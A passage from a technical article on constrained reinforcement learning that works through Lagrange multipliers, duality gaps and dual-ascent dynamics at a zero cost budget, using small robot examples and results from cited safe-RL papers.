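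maximise 9x + 10y subject to x + y = 1, 0.01y ≤ d, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0,

and its dual is

minimise φ + dλ subject to φ ≥ 9, φ + 0.01λ ≥ 10, λ ≥ 0.

At d = 0.005, the dual objective is φ + 0.005λ. Raising λ beyond 100 increases the objective without allowing a smaller φ, so λ = 100 is the only optimum and the value is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5. At d = 0, λ drops out of the objective, so every λ ≥ 100 is optimal. In the dual for a general CMDP, which Chen and colleagues write with one variable φ(s) for each state, λ also enters the objective only as a product with the budget, so the optimal multipliers have no upper limit when the budget is zero.

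*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, has a picture that shows the same thing geometrically. With the signs reversed for rewards, each policy is a point with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. An exact multiplier for budget d is the slope of a line that passes through (d, v(d)) and has no policy above it. If some policy lies strictly to the left of d, the slope is bounded, because too steep a line would pass below that policy. At d = 0, no policy lies to the left, so if one line fits, every steeper line fits too, with no upper limit on the slope. In a finite problem, the points fill a polygon, and the top edge that starts at (0, v(0)) has a finite slope, so at least one line fits.

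The case d = 0 also has a proof without linear programming. For a fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Each gives a line J_r(π) − λJ_c(π), and g(λ) is the height of the highest line at λ. The lines of policies that break the rule slope downwards, so beyond some λ the highest line belongs to a policy that obeys it, and this policy has return v(0). So with a zero budget some optimal policy is deterministic, whereas the robot with a budget of 0.3 had to randomise, taking the short route three times out of ten.

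### A continuous speed: no gap, but no exact multiplier

Now suppose the robot chooses a speed a between 0 and 1. It earns a and breaks the rule with probability a². (This would happen if a violation needed two independent faults at once, each with probability a.) The robot is certain to comply only if it stands still, so v(0) = 0.

Randomising over speeds does not help, because the square of the average speed is never larger than the average of the squared speeds. With a budget of d, the average speed can therefore be at most √d, and driving at exactly that speed achieves it. So

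v(d) = √d for 0 ≤ d ≤ 1.

At d = 0, the Lagrangian for speed a is a − λa². If λ is at least 1/2, the best speed is 1/(2λ), and the dual function is g(λ) = 1/(4λ). For smaller λ, the robot drives at full speed and g(λ) = 1 − λ.

| Price λ | Best speed | Violation probability | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 | 0.00025 |

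As λ grows, g(λ) approaches 0, which is v(0), so there is no duality gap. But g(λ) stays above 0 for every finite λ, so no exact multiplier exists. At λ = 10, the robot still breaks the rule once in 400 trips, and no larger λ stops the violations entirely. This is because the ratio of reward to violation probability at speed a is a/a² = 1/a, which has no upper limit as a approaches 0. However large λ is, any positive speed below 1/λ earns more reward than it loses to the penalty.

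If the controller offers only the speeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the problem is finite and an exact multiplier must exist. The smallest is 10, the ratio for the slowest speed above zero. In steps of 0.01 the smallest exact multiplier is 100, and in steps of 0.001 it is 1,000. An exact multiplier still exists at each finer step size, but how large it must be depends on the step size the designer chooses.

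Now suppose the cost is the speed a instead of a². Standing still is again the only policy with zero cost, so the constrained problem has the same solution. But the ratio is now 1 at every speed, and any multiplier of 1 or more is exact. An exact multiplier therefore requires the cost to rise fast enough as the agent leaves the set of compliant policies, which can't be determined from the set alone.

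### Free waiting: a duality gap of 1

Suppose a person may be in the corridor, and the rule forbids the robot to enter while anyone is inside. The robot cannot see in. Each round it waits halves the chance that someone is still there, so crossing after n rounds breaks the rule with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Crossing earns a reward of 1 whenever it happens, and never crossing earns 0. There is no discounting and no limit on the number of rounds.

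With any positive budget d, the robot can wait until 2⁻ⁿ is below d and then cross, so v(d) = 1. With a budget of zero, it can never cross, because the risk is positive after every finite wait. So v(0) = 0, and v jumps by 1 at d = 0. The dual function is the least upper bound of 1 − λ2⁻ⁿ over all n. This is 1 for every λ, because a long enough wait makes the expected penalty arbitrarily small. Even when λ is a million, the expected penalty after waiting 30 rounds is less than 0.001. The dual value is 1 and the constrained value is 0, so the duality gap is 1.

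Many engineers would accept a policy that breaks the rule less than once in a billion trips. In that sense, the gap indicates a very brittle constraint more than it indicates danger. But the Lagrangian and the constrained problem lead to opposite behaviour, and no multiplier, however large, makes the robot stay out.

If the robot can wait at most 30 rounds, the problem is finite, the gap vanishes, and the smallest exact multiplier is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If waiting has no limit but the discount factor is 0.99, crossing after n rounds earns 0.99ⁿ at a discounted cost of 0.495ⁿ. Both approach 0 as n grows, so v no longer jumps. However, the ratio of reward to cost is 2ⁿ, which grows without limit, so there is still no exact multiplier. v is also extremely steep near a budget of zero, because waiting 20 rounds earns 0.82 at a discounted cost of less than one in a million.

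The discounted version agrees with a condition that Chen and colleagues take from Altman's book. With countably many states, strong duality holds for discounted problems if the cost of each step is bounded below, as automaton costs are. For total costs, Altman (1998) proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that two linear programs for countably many states have equal values under appropriate conditions, and he approximates the problem by finite ones without needing a Slater-type condition. The free-waiting problem shows that some condition is necessary.

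This kind of gap can also occur in an ordinary convex problem. Lecture slides from Stanford give the example of minimising e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1. The constraint function is never negative and the budget is zero, as with automaton costs. The constraint forces x to be 0, so the best value is 1. But for any x, a large enough y makes x²/y arbitrarily small, just as a long wait does for the robot's risk. For any multiplier, choosing a large x and then a large enough y therefore brings the Lagrangian arbitrarily close to 0, so the gap is again 1.

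### A test for the gap and for exact multipliers

For any problem with a non-negative cost, how v behaves near d = 0 determines the answer to both questions. Suppose that every policy's total reward lies between −M and M and that at least one policy has zero cost. Let v(0⁺) be the limit of v(d) as d falls to 0.

1. Take any d > 0. A policy with a cost of at most d has a Lagrangian of at least J_r(π) − λd. Hence g(λ) ≥ v(d) − λd. Letting d fall to 0 gives g(λ) ≥ v(0⁺) for every λ.
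2. Take a small ε > 0 and set λ = 2M/ε. A policy with a cost of at most ε has a Lagrangian of at most v(ε). A policy with a higher cost has a Lagrangian below M − 2M = −M, which is no larger than v(ε). Hence g(λ) ≤ v(ε). As ε falls to 0, this upper bound approaches v(0⁺).

The dual value is therefore v(0⁺), and the duality gap at a zero budget is v(0⁺) − v(0). The proof does not use concavity or Slater's condition, so the result also holds for a restricted class of policies if the class contains a policy with zero cost.

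A price λ is exact when no policy's Lagrangian exceeds v(0). In terms of v, this means v(d) − λd ≤ v(0) for every d > 0, or

(v(d) − v(0)) / d ≤ λ for every d > 0.

An exact multiplier exists if and only if the ratio on the left is bounded above, and the smallest exact multiplier is the ratio's least upper bound. Because v is concave when the agent can randomise between policies, the ratio is largest near d = 0, where it approaches the slope of v at 0.

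| Problem | v(d) for small d > 0 | v(0) | Duality gap | (v(d) − v(0))/d | Exact multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 9 + 100d | 9 | 0 | 100 | every λ ≥ 100 |
| Continuous speed | √d | 0 | 0 | 1/√d | none |
| Free waiting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/d | none |

The lecture slides *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* use the term "Lagrange multiplier" only for a λ that is exact in this sense. By that definition, the speed problem has no Lagrange multiplier, although its duality gap is zero.

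A high price still limits violations when no exact multiplier exists. If π maximises the Lagrangian at price λ, its Lagrangian is at least v(0), and rearranging gives

J_c(π) ≤ (J_r(π) − v(0)) / λ.

If breaking the rule can add at most 1 to the total reward, a multiplier of 1,000 keeps the expected cost at or below 0.001. This bound applies to a policy that maximises the Lagrangian. Gradient-based training may not find such a policy when violations are rare.

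### Bounded multipliers and Slater's condition

Together, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) and *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) show that if a convex problem satisfies Slater's condition and has a finite optimal value, its optimal multipliers form a non-empty bounded set. Conversely, if a convex problem with inequality constraints has an optimal solution and its exact multipliers form a non-empty bounded set, Slater's condition holds.

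For automaton costs at a zero budget, the set of exact multipliers is either empty or unbounded. Since the cost is never negative, g(λ) cannot rise as λ rises, and by weak duality it cannot fall below v(0). If g reaches v(0) at some λ, it therefore stays there for every higher λ. The set is empty in the speed problem, and in the problem with two routes it contains every λ above some level.

Gauvin (1977), in *A necessary and sufficient regularity condition to have bounded multipliers in nonconvex programming*, extended this equivalence to nonconvex problems by replacing Slater's condition with the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition. This matters for reinforcement learning because a CMDP is not convex in the action probabilities. For a problem with only inequality constraints, the condition requires a direction in which every constraint that currently holds with equality decreases at a rate above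 zero. *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (2021) restates his result that the multipliers at a local optimum form a non-empty bounded set if and only if this condition holds there. For convex problems, the condition is equivalent to Slater's, as *A Lagrange Multiplier Expression Method for Bilevel Polynomial Optimization* (2020) notes.

A policy that obeys the rule already has the lowest possible cost, so no direction can reduce it and the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition fails. Both possible outcomes appear in the worked problems. For the two routes, the task is to maximise 9 + p subject to 0.01p ≤ 0 and p ≥ 0. Let μ ≥ 0 be the multiplier of the second constraint. At the optimum p = 0, the derivatives must balance:

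1 − 0.01λ + μ = 0, so λ = 100(1 + μ).

As μ increases from 0, λ takes every value from 100 upwards, the same half-line as before. For the continuous speed, the constraints are a² ≤ 0 and a ≥ 0. The derivative of a² is zero at a = 0, so the equation becomes 1 − λ · 0 + μ = 0. No μ ≥ 0 satisfies this, so the set of multipliers is empty.

Changing the reward can change the smallest exact multiplier, or whether one exists, but it cannot make the set of multipliers both non-empty and bounded. *Intrinsic formulation of KKT conditions and constraint qualifications on smooth manifolds* (2018) includes the result that if the set is non-empty and bounded for even one objective for which the point is a local optimum, the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition must hold. That condition depends only on the constraints, so changing the reward cannot restore it.

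### The zero-duality-gap theorem for continuous problems

Robots usually have continuous states and actions, so the linear-programming theorem for finite problems does not cover them directly. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved strong duality for discounted problems with states and actions in compact (here, closed and bounded) sets. They assume bounded rewards and Slater's condition.

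Their proof uses the best reward as a function of a shift in the constraint, which is v in different notation. For any two budgets, we can take a weighted average of the best policies' occupancy measures. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy produces this average. Its reward and cost are the weighted averages of the originals, so v is concave. By a standard result, concavity and Slater's condition together imply strong duality.

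The argument uses Slater's condition only in the last step. A concave function can jump at the edge, as v does in the free-waiting problem, but it is continuous to the right of the edge. Slater's condition ensures that the budget lies there.

Compactness can rule out a jump in v at a budget of zero. Suppose that each step's expected reward and cost are continuous in the state and action, and that the set of occupancy measures is compact in a topology that makes the expected totals continuous. Take a sequence of policies whose costs fall to 0 and whose rewards approach v(0⁺). A subsequence of their occupancy measures converges to the occupancy measure of some policy. By continuity, this policy has zero cost and earns v(0⁺), so v(0) = v(0⁺) and there is no duality gap. The speed problem meets these conditions and has no gap, but it also has no exact multiplier, so compactness guarantees only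 part of what Slater's condition does.

Later papers often keep the assumption because they rely on the theorem. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) replaces plain averages with risk-averse measures of reward, rewrites its problem in the form that Paternain and colleagues studied, and so assumes Slater's condition too. *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) uses the condition to prove that a pair of linear programs both have optimal solutions and equal values. Those programs have infinitely many variables, because an occupancy measure in continuous time must cover every instant. The duality theorem for finite linear programs doesn't apply to them, so without some further condition, an optimal solution could fail to exist or the two values could differ.

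### Softmax and Gaussian policies may have no feasible member

A compliant policy may exist that a learning algorithm cannot represent. Paternain and colleagues consider families of policies, such as neural networks, that can approximate any policy to within ε, meaning that the action probabilities in each state differ by at most ε in total. They show that the occupancy measures then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the rewards and costs are also close. With a positive budget and some slack, a policy can remain feasible despite a small error in its cost, but with a zero budget, any positive cost makes it infeasible.

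A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a learned score. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every action keeps some probability. If the long route's score is 10 higher than the shortcut's, the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.000045 and breaks the rule with probability 0.00000045. A larger finite difference makes these probabilities smaller but never zero. A softmax policy also gives every finite sequence of actions a positive probability, so it can have zero cost only if no sequence of actions could break the rule, in which case the rule is redundant.

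This applies to some of the methods with the strongest guarantees. Ding and colleagues prove their main result for softmax policies. Chen and colleagues multiply each action's probability by an exponential factor each round and then rescale, so an action that starts with positive probability never reaches zero in a finite number of rounds.

Continuous actions have the same problem. Suppose the speed controller samples from a Gaussian distribution with a positive standard deviation and clips the result to [0, 1]. Whatever the mean, the sampled speed is sometimes positive, so the robot's violation probability is above zero. A Gaussian policy could still comply if its actions were clipped to a range that is certainly safe.

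If the class contains no zero-cost policy, v(0) does not exist for that class. For the two routes, softmax policies can still get arbitrarily close to 9 + 100d at every budget d between 0 and 0.01, so the dual value remains 9. When the multiplier is above 100, the Lagrangian keeps improving as the shortcut's probability falls, so no softmax policy attains the best value. This is easy to fix here, because a robot that always takes the most probable action after training will follow the long route. In a larger problem, the most probable action may be unsafe in some states.

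### Average reward: strong duality without Slater's condition

Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, separate the two uses of Slater's condition. They study agents that run forever and maximise the average reward per step, with a limit on a second average. They assume finitely many states and actions and a weakly communicating MDP, meaning that the agent can travel between any two states under some policy, apart from states to which no policy keeps returning. They prove that if the constrained problem is feasible, it has no duality gap and a finite optimal multiplier exists.

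The usual linear-programming argument needs repair here. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities whenever it returns to a state. Let P be the polytope of long-run frequencies of states and actions that satisfy the balance equations, and let Q be the set of frequencies that stationary policies can produce from the starting state. Suppose a robot starts at one of two charging stations. Spending half its time at each station and none on the road between them satisfies the balance equations. But no stationary policy achieves this, because under such a policy a robot that keeps visiting both stations must spend a positive fraction of its time travelling. So Q lacks some boundary points of P, and it may not be convex.

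Yu and colleagues show that Q contains the relative interior and all the corners of P. They use the interior to show that the constrained problem has the same optimal value over Q as over P. Linear-programming duality then applies to P. For a fixed multiplier, a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, so the dual function is also the same for both sets.

If the cost is never negative, some policy can incur it, and the budget is zero, then the compliant frequencies all lie on the boundary of P, so the argument from the interior isn't enough. However, they form a face of P, and the best value on a face is reached at one of its corners. Each corner of the face is also a corner of P and therefore belongs to Q, so the two optimal values still agree.

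Only the learning algorithm uses Slater's condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a margin of m, Yu and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier is at most 1/m. Their algorithm must be given m and keeps λ between 0 and 2/m. After T steps, its regret and constraint violation are both of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier method in this setting. However, the regret bound includes the factor 2/m. At a zero budget, the theorem still provides a finite multiplier, but the algorithm has no m from which to set the range of λ. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also takes strong duality from the theorem and uses Slater's condition to bound the multiplier.

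A zero budget is also a weaker requirement when the cost is a long-run average. A robot that breaks the rule fifty times on its first day and never again has a long-run average cost of zero. If the automaton stays in Violated forever and charges only on entry, every policy has an average cost of zero, so the constraint excludes nothing. A designer could instead charge 1 for every step in Violated, and then the average cost of a stationary policy equals the probability that it ever breaks the rule. But the robot can never leave Violated, so the product MDP is not weakly communicating. If a compliant policy exists, the product MDP is multichain, which means that under some policy the robot can end up in any one of several separate sets of states and stay there forever. Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality over stationary policies holds in that case.

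## Multipliers trained by gradient steps on rare violations

For the two routes, the smallest exact multiplier came out at 100 because we knew the shortcut's extra reward and its violation probability. A learning agent knows neither at the start. It has to break the rule, observe the cost and adjust λ by dual ascent. With a budget of zero and one update per episode, the update is

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + ηC_k,

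where C_k is the cost measured in episode k. As before, λ can rise but never fall. Adding up K updates gives

(λ_K − λ₀) / η = C₀ + C₁ + … + C_{K−1}.

If each episode costs 1 when the robot breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side is the number of violations so far. The multiplier is therefore a count of violations, scaled by the step size and added to the starting value. (Some programs pass the measured cost through an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each step. λ is then no longer an exact count, but it still can't fall.)

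### A thousand violations to learn one multiplier

Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0, uses a step size of 0.1 and always takes the better route for the current λ. While λ is below 100, the better route is the shortcut, which breaks the rule once in 100 episodes. Each violation raises λ by 0.1, so λ reaches 100 after about 1,000 violations, or about 100,000 episodes. The robot then switches to the long route and λ stops rising.

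When violations are rarer, many more of them occur before the multiplier is large enough to prevent them. If the shortcut earns an extra 1 and breaks the rule with probability p, the smallest exact multiplier is 1/p. Reaching it takes 1/(ηp) violations and 1/(ηp²) episodes. At η = 0.1 and p = 0.001, that is 10,000 violations in 10 million episodes. Averaging the cost over a batch before each update also slows the growth of λ if the step size stays the same. With batches of 100 episodes and p = 0.01, the robot would commit 100,000 violations before it changed its route.

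A step size of 10 would cut the original 1,000 violations to 10, and a starting value of 200 would avoid them altogether. Neither change does any harm in this problem, because every λ from 100 upwards is exact and the robot immediately finds the best route for each λ. A neural network that learns gradually may do badly if λ starts high. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that Lagrangian methods are very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value when the limit is zero, because the multiplier can only increase. If it starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it starts too high, the agent may stay overcautious.

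In the example, λ stops rising only because the robot never takes the shortcut again. Many agents keep trying actions that look inferior, in case their estimates are wrong. If the robot continues to take the shortcut in 5% of episodes, it breaks the rule once in 2,000 episodes, and λ rises by another 50 every million episodes. Ten million episodes after the switch, λ is about 600. The long route has been the better choice since the switch, so the extra 500 reflects only how long the robot has been exploring.

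### The speed problem: λ grows as the cube root of time

No multiplier is exact in the problem with a continuous speed, so λ keeps rising even if the robot always drives at the best speed for the current λ. That speed is 1/(2λ), and the violation probability is 1/(4λ²). Treating the episodes as continuous time t, we get

dλ/dt = η / (4λ²), so λ³ ≈ 3ηt/4.

The formula leaves out the first few episodes, when λ is below 1/2 and the robot drives at full speed. With η = 0.1, it gives the following values.

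| Episodes | λ | Violations so far | Current violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 42 | 0.014 |
| 1 million | 42 | 420 | 0.00014 |
| 1 billion | 420 | 4,200 | 0.0000014 |

A thousand times more training makes λ ten times larger and violations a hundred times rarer. The robot approaches the right policy, which is to stand still, and an engineer who can accept one violation in 7,000 trips could stop after a million episodes. However, λ can keep rising whether the robot is approaching compliance, as in the speed problem, merely exploring, as on the two routes, or being carried into the corridor by the conveyor belt whatever it does. The violation rate is more informative because it falls towards zero in the first case and levels off in the other two.

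### What a large multiplier does to the reward

The agent learns from the combined signal r − λc, which becomes large when λ is large. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warns that this can destabilise actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Large values of λ also amplify sampling error. If the shortcut's violation probability is 0.01, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.01. At λ = 100, this becomes an error of about 1 in the penalty, as large as the shortcut's advantage in reward.

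A common remedy is to divide the combined signal by 1 + λ, which keeps its size bounded. The reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so the reward keeps about 1% of its original weight at λ = 100 and about 0.1% at λ = 1,000. With ordinary gradient steps at λ = 100, a robot that has stopped breaking the rule would learn to deliver parcels about a hundred times more slowly than at λ = 0. Adam can restore the overall step size, but it doesn't change the ratio between reward and cost, so errors in the cost estimates can still outweigh the reward.

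*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this criticism of the rescaling and adds that the problem gets worse during training as λ grows. The paper's method replaces the multiplier with a budget z for the task objective, and minimises the larger of the worst breach of the safety condition and the amount by which the task objective exceeds z. Since z is only subtracted, a large z does not enlarge the gradients.

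The paper also tested a Lagrangian method, with PID control of the multiplier, at a cost threshold of 0. In the simplest task, a point on a line had to settle in a target interval while keeping its position and speed within limits. From starting states where safety was possible, the Lagrangian method was safe every time and always reached the target. Its task cost was 1.314, only 5% above the unconstrained agent's 1.251, although the paper describes it as much larger. The new method's cost was 1.285, and a fixed penalty of 10 gave 1.299, also with no violations. So a Lagrangian method can work at a zero threshold, at least in a small problem with deterministic dynamics. However, *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), which extends the new method to several agents, reports unstable training and poor practical performance for Lagrangian methods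 at a zero threshold.

### Oscillation at a small positive budget

At a positive budget, λ can fall as well as rise, which creates a different problem, oscillation. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that dual ascent is integral control, because λ accumulates past errors. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling. It therefore peaks when the cost returns to the budget, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. By then λ is too high, so the cost drops below the budget, and λ falls until the cost climbs back. The paper damps these cycles with PID control, which also responds to the current error and its rate of change.

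*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) reports such cycles at a cost limit of 25, where the cost curves of PPO-Lagrangian looked like sine waves. At a zero budget, λ cannot fall, so any overshoot in λ is permanent.

A small positive budget allows λ to fall, but each update is based on very little information. Suppose d = 0.001, the robot updates λ after every 100 episodes, and its violation probability per episode is exactly 0.001. A batch has no violations with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and λ then falls by 0.001 times the step size. After a batch with one violation, the measured cost is 0.01 and λ rises by 0.009 times the step size. These changes cancel on average, but λ typically drifts down for about ten batches and then jumps.

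If the violation probability tripled to 0.003, 74% of batches would still show no violation, and λ would fall after each of them. The policy can therefore become more dangerous while the penalty shrinks. Estimating a violation probability of 0.001 to within about 10% requires roughly 100 violations, which would take about 100,000 episodes to observe, and the policy may have changed many times by then.

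In the two-route example, the best policy at d = 0.001 takes the shortcut one time in ten. But a robot that always takes the better route for the current λ uses the shortcut every time when λ is below 100 and never when λ is above 100. On average, λ rises by 0.009 times the step size per batch when it is below 100 and falls by 0.001 times the step size when it is above, so it spends about nine batches above 100 for every batch below. The violation rate averaged over training is 0.001, as intended, but the policy at any given moment either breaks the rule ten times as often as the budget allows or leaves the budget unused. Which of these policies the engineer gets depends on when training stops.

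A real policy also takes time to respond to a new λ. The usual advice is to change λ much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can settle before the penalty changes again. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) and *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) both do this. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe the drawback in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps violating the constraint while the multiplier is too low, then gives the constraint too much weight once the multiplier has risen too far. With a zero budget, halving λ's step size doubles the number of violations needed to reach a given λ.

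### Errors in learned cost estimates

The updates to λ described so far use violations that the agent actually committed. Off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies so that they need fewer new trials, often use a network's prediction of each action's total future cost instead. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why errors in this prediction do more damage than errors in predicted reward. An agent can still choose well if its reward estimates are all wrong but rank the actions correctly. The update to λ, however, compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the true cost is just above the budget and the estimate is just below it, λ decreases when it should increase.

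The estimates also tend to be too low. When λ is positive, the policy favours actions with low predicted costs, and some of these predictions are low only by mistake. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.01, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.005, with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.005 three times out of four and 0.015 otherwise, which averages 0.0075. The agent therefore underestimates the cost of its choice by a quarter on average, although neither estimate is biased. These low values then become training targets for the costs of earlier states, so the error can build up.

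To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm. During training on two tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes at a time and compared its average discounted cost with the network's prediction. They found that the network severely underestimated the cost and that the policy complied poorly with the cost limit.

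As a remedy, Wu and colleagues train several cost networks from different starting weights and use the mean prediction plus k times the standard deviation, so that disagreement between the networks counts as extra cost. They also add a quadratic penalty from the augmented Lagrangian method to damp the oscillations. In tests with six random seeds, setting k = 0 caused significantly more violations, and on two Safety Gym tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, the agent never settled within the limit. Removing the quadratic penalty caused severe oscillations. On PointButton2, even the cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the sparse cost signal. This problem could also affect automaton costs, which are even sparser when violations are rare.

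The study considers positive limits. At a zero budget, the same remedy could keep λ rising after the agent has learned to obey the rule. The true cost is then 0, but any disagreement between the networks tends to push the cautious estimate above 0, and each positive estimate raises λ. Underestimation would be just as much of a problem, because λ stops rising when the predicted cost is 0, even if violations continue.

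### Six tasks where the aim is zero cost

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared five safe learning methods on tasks where the final policy should have no cost. Every unsafe step cost 1 and all others cost 0. An unconstrained algorithm, TD3, served as a reference. The Lagrangian method was off-policy and had a single adaptive multiplier. The paper's own method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), trains the policy with a fixed penalty factor of 5 and then corrects each action in up to 20 small steps to reduce its predicted cost. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps at the end of training, averaged over five random seeds.

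| Task | TD3 | Lagrangian | USL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.34 | 27.17 | 0.63 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.40 | 5.77 | 0.17 |
| Safety Gym navigation | 5.41 | 2.47 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.17 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.81 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

The Lagrangian method reduced unsafe steps in every task but came close to zero only in the pole-balancing task. Its worst result, in the speed-limit task, had a 95% confidence interval of ±14 percentage points, so results varied widely between seeds. The robot-arm figure, 6.28 ± 4.44, matches another method's in the study exactly, so one of the two may be a copying error. USL was safer than the Lagrangian method in all six tasks, but its return in Safety Gym was about half as high (6.36 versus 12.28).

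Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the Lagrangian method's trouble to the multiplier. Its oscillations appeared in the learning curves, and raising its learning rate could sharply degrade performance. When they tested USL without the action correction, leaving only the fixed penalty, the four-legged robot was unsafe on 5.05% of steps, compared with 27.17% under the adaptive multiplier. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of adapting λ, because USL also differs in penalising each state's predicted excess separately.

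Zhang and colleagues aimed for zero violations, but in training they required only that the predicted discounted cost stay at or below 0.1 in every state. By their calculation, this rules out any violation that is certain to occur within the next 100 steps. But it would permit an action with a 10% chance of an immediate violation and no risk afterwards. The limit also let λ fall, so the study is evidence of oscillation near zero but does not test a multiplier that can only rise. Zhang and colleagues avoided a near-zero limit on the total cost of an episode because, they write, agents trained that way often fail to improve or still incur some cost. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) similarly warns that very small thresholds can produce policies that fail at their task.

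### Experiments at a limit of exactly zero

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero. They ran ten existing algorithms on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. They report the fraction of episodes with no violation, which they call the safety probability. The table gives this fraction, then the average reward, for two Lagrangian methods and their own algorithm, SB-TRPO. TRPO-Lagrangian differs from PPO-Lagrangian mainly in how it limits each change to the policy.

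| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.86 / 8.7 | 0.81 / 13 | 0.99 / 7.5 |
| Point Push | 0.59 / −0.47 | 0.78 / −0.65 | 0.79 / 0.43 |
| Car Push | 0.65 / −0.20 | 0.89 / −0.21 | 0.71 / 0.53 |
| Point Goal | 0.47 / 2.8 | 0.79 / 0.11 | 0.68 / 2.4 |
| Car Goal | 0.45 / 2.6 | 0.75 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 2.1 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0.58 / 890 | 0.60 / 160 | 1.00 / 860 |
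| Swimmer Velocity | 0.57 / 40 | 0.33 / 21 | 0.98 / 49 |

On the two Goal tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned a good reward but broke the rule in more than half of its episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian was safer but earned almost nothing. Wagner and colleagues expect these outcomes from a multiplier that is too low and too high, respectively. Results also varied widely between seeds. On Hopper Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian had a safety probability of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which would fit three runs that always complied and two that never did. A multiplier that cannot fall could contribute to this spread, because a run with many early violations keeps its high λ for the rest of training. But seeds also change the network's starting weights and its exploration, so the spread alone does not identify the cause.

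SB-TRPO has no multiplier. At each update, it estimates the largest cost reduction it could achieve without changing the policy too much, requires 75% of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost and the best reward achievable at zero cost, in any finite MDP where some policy has zero cost. The proof does not need a strictly feasible policy. Requiring 100% of the reduction gives constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method that works only on reducing cost until the policy is feasible. CPO was safer than SB-TRPO on both Goal tasks, with safety probabilities of 0.86 and 0.82, but its average rewards there were negative. Methods that do not learn a multiplier by dual ascent can therefore also earn poor rewards when the cost limit is zero.

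A limit of 15 did not fix the existing algorithms' problems either. On the easier tasks, they used the allowance and became much less safe without gaining substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they gained modestly more reward but became clearly less safe.

Even SB-TRPO broke the rule in 21% to 34% of episodes on the four Push and Goal tasks. These rates come from training episodes, and every policy sampled its actions from a Gaussian distribution, so random exploration may have caused some of the violations. Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse cost signals and noisy gradients limit every method they tested, and they recommend adding separate safeguards at deployment.

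## PID-controlled multipliers

Dual ascent at a positive budget overshoots in the same way as an oven whose controller only adds up past temperature errors. Engineers usually correct this with PID control, which combines a term proportional to the current error (P), the integral of past errors (I) and the error's rate of change, or derivative (D). Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel apply PID control to λ in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Their method has more settings to tune than dual ascent, but it worked well at the positive budgets they tested, and *CSPO* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. At a budget of zero, the P and D terms vanish in any batch without a violation, leaving only the integral term, which is dual ascent.

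### The PID update

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost J_C and computes four numbers:

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max( 0, J_C − J_prev )

I ← max( 0, I + Δ )

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

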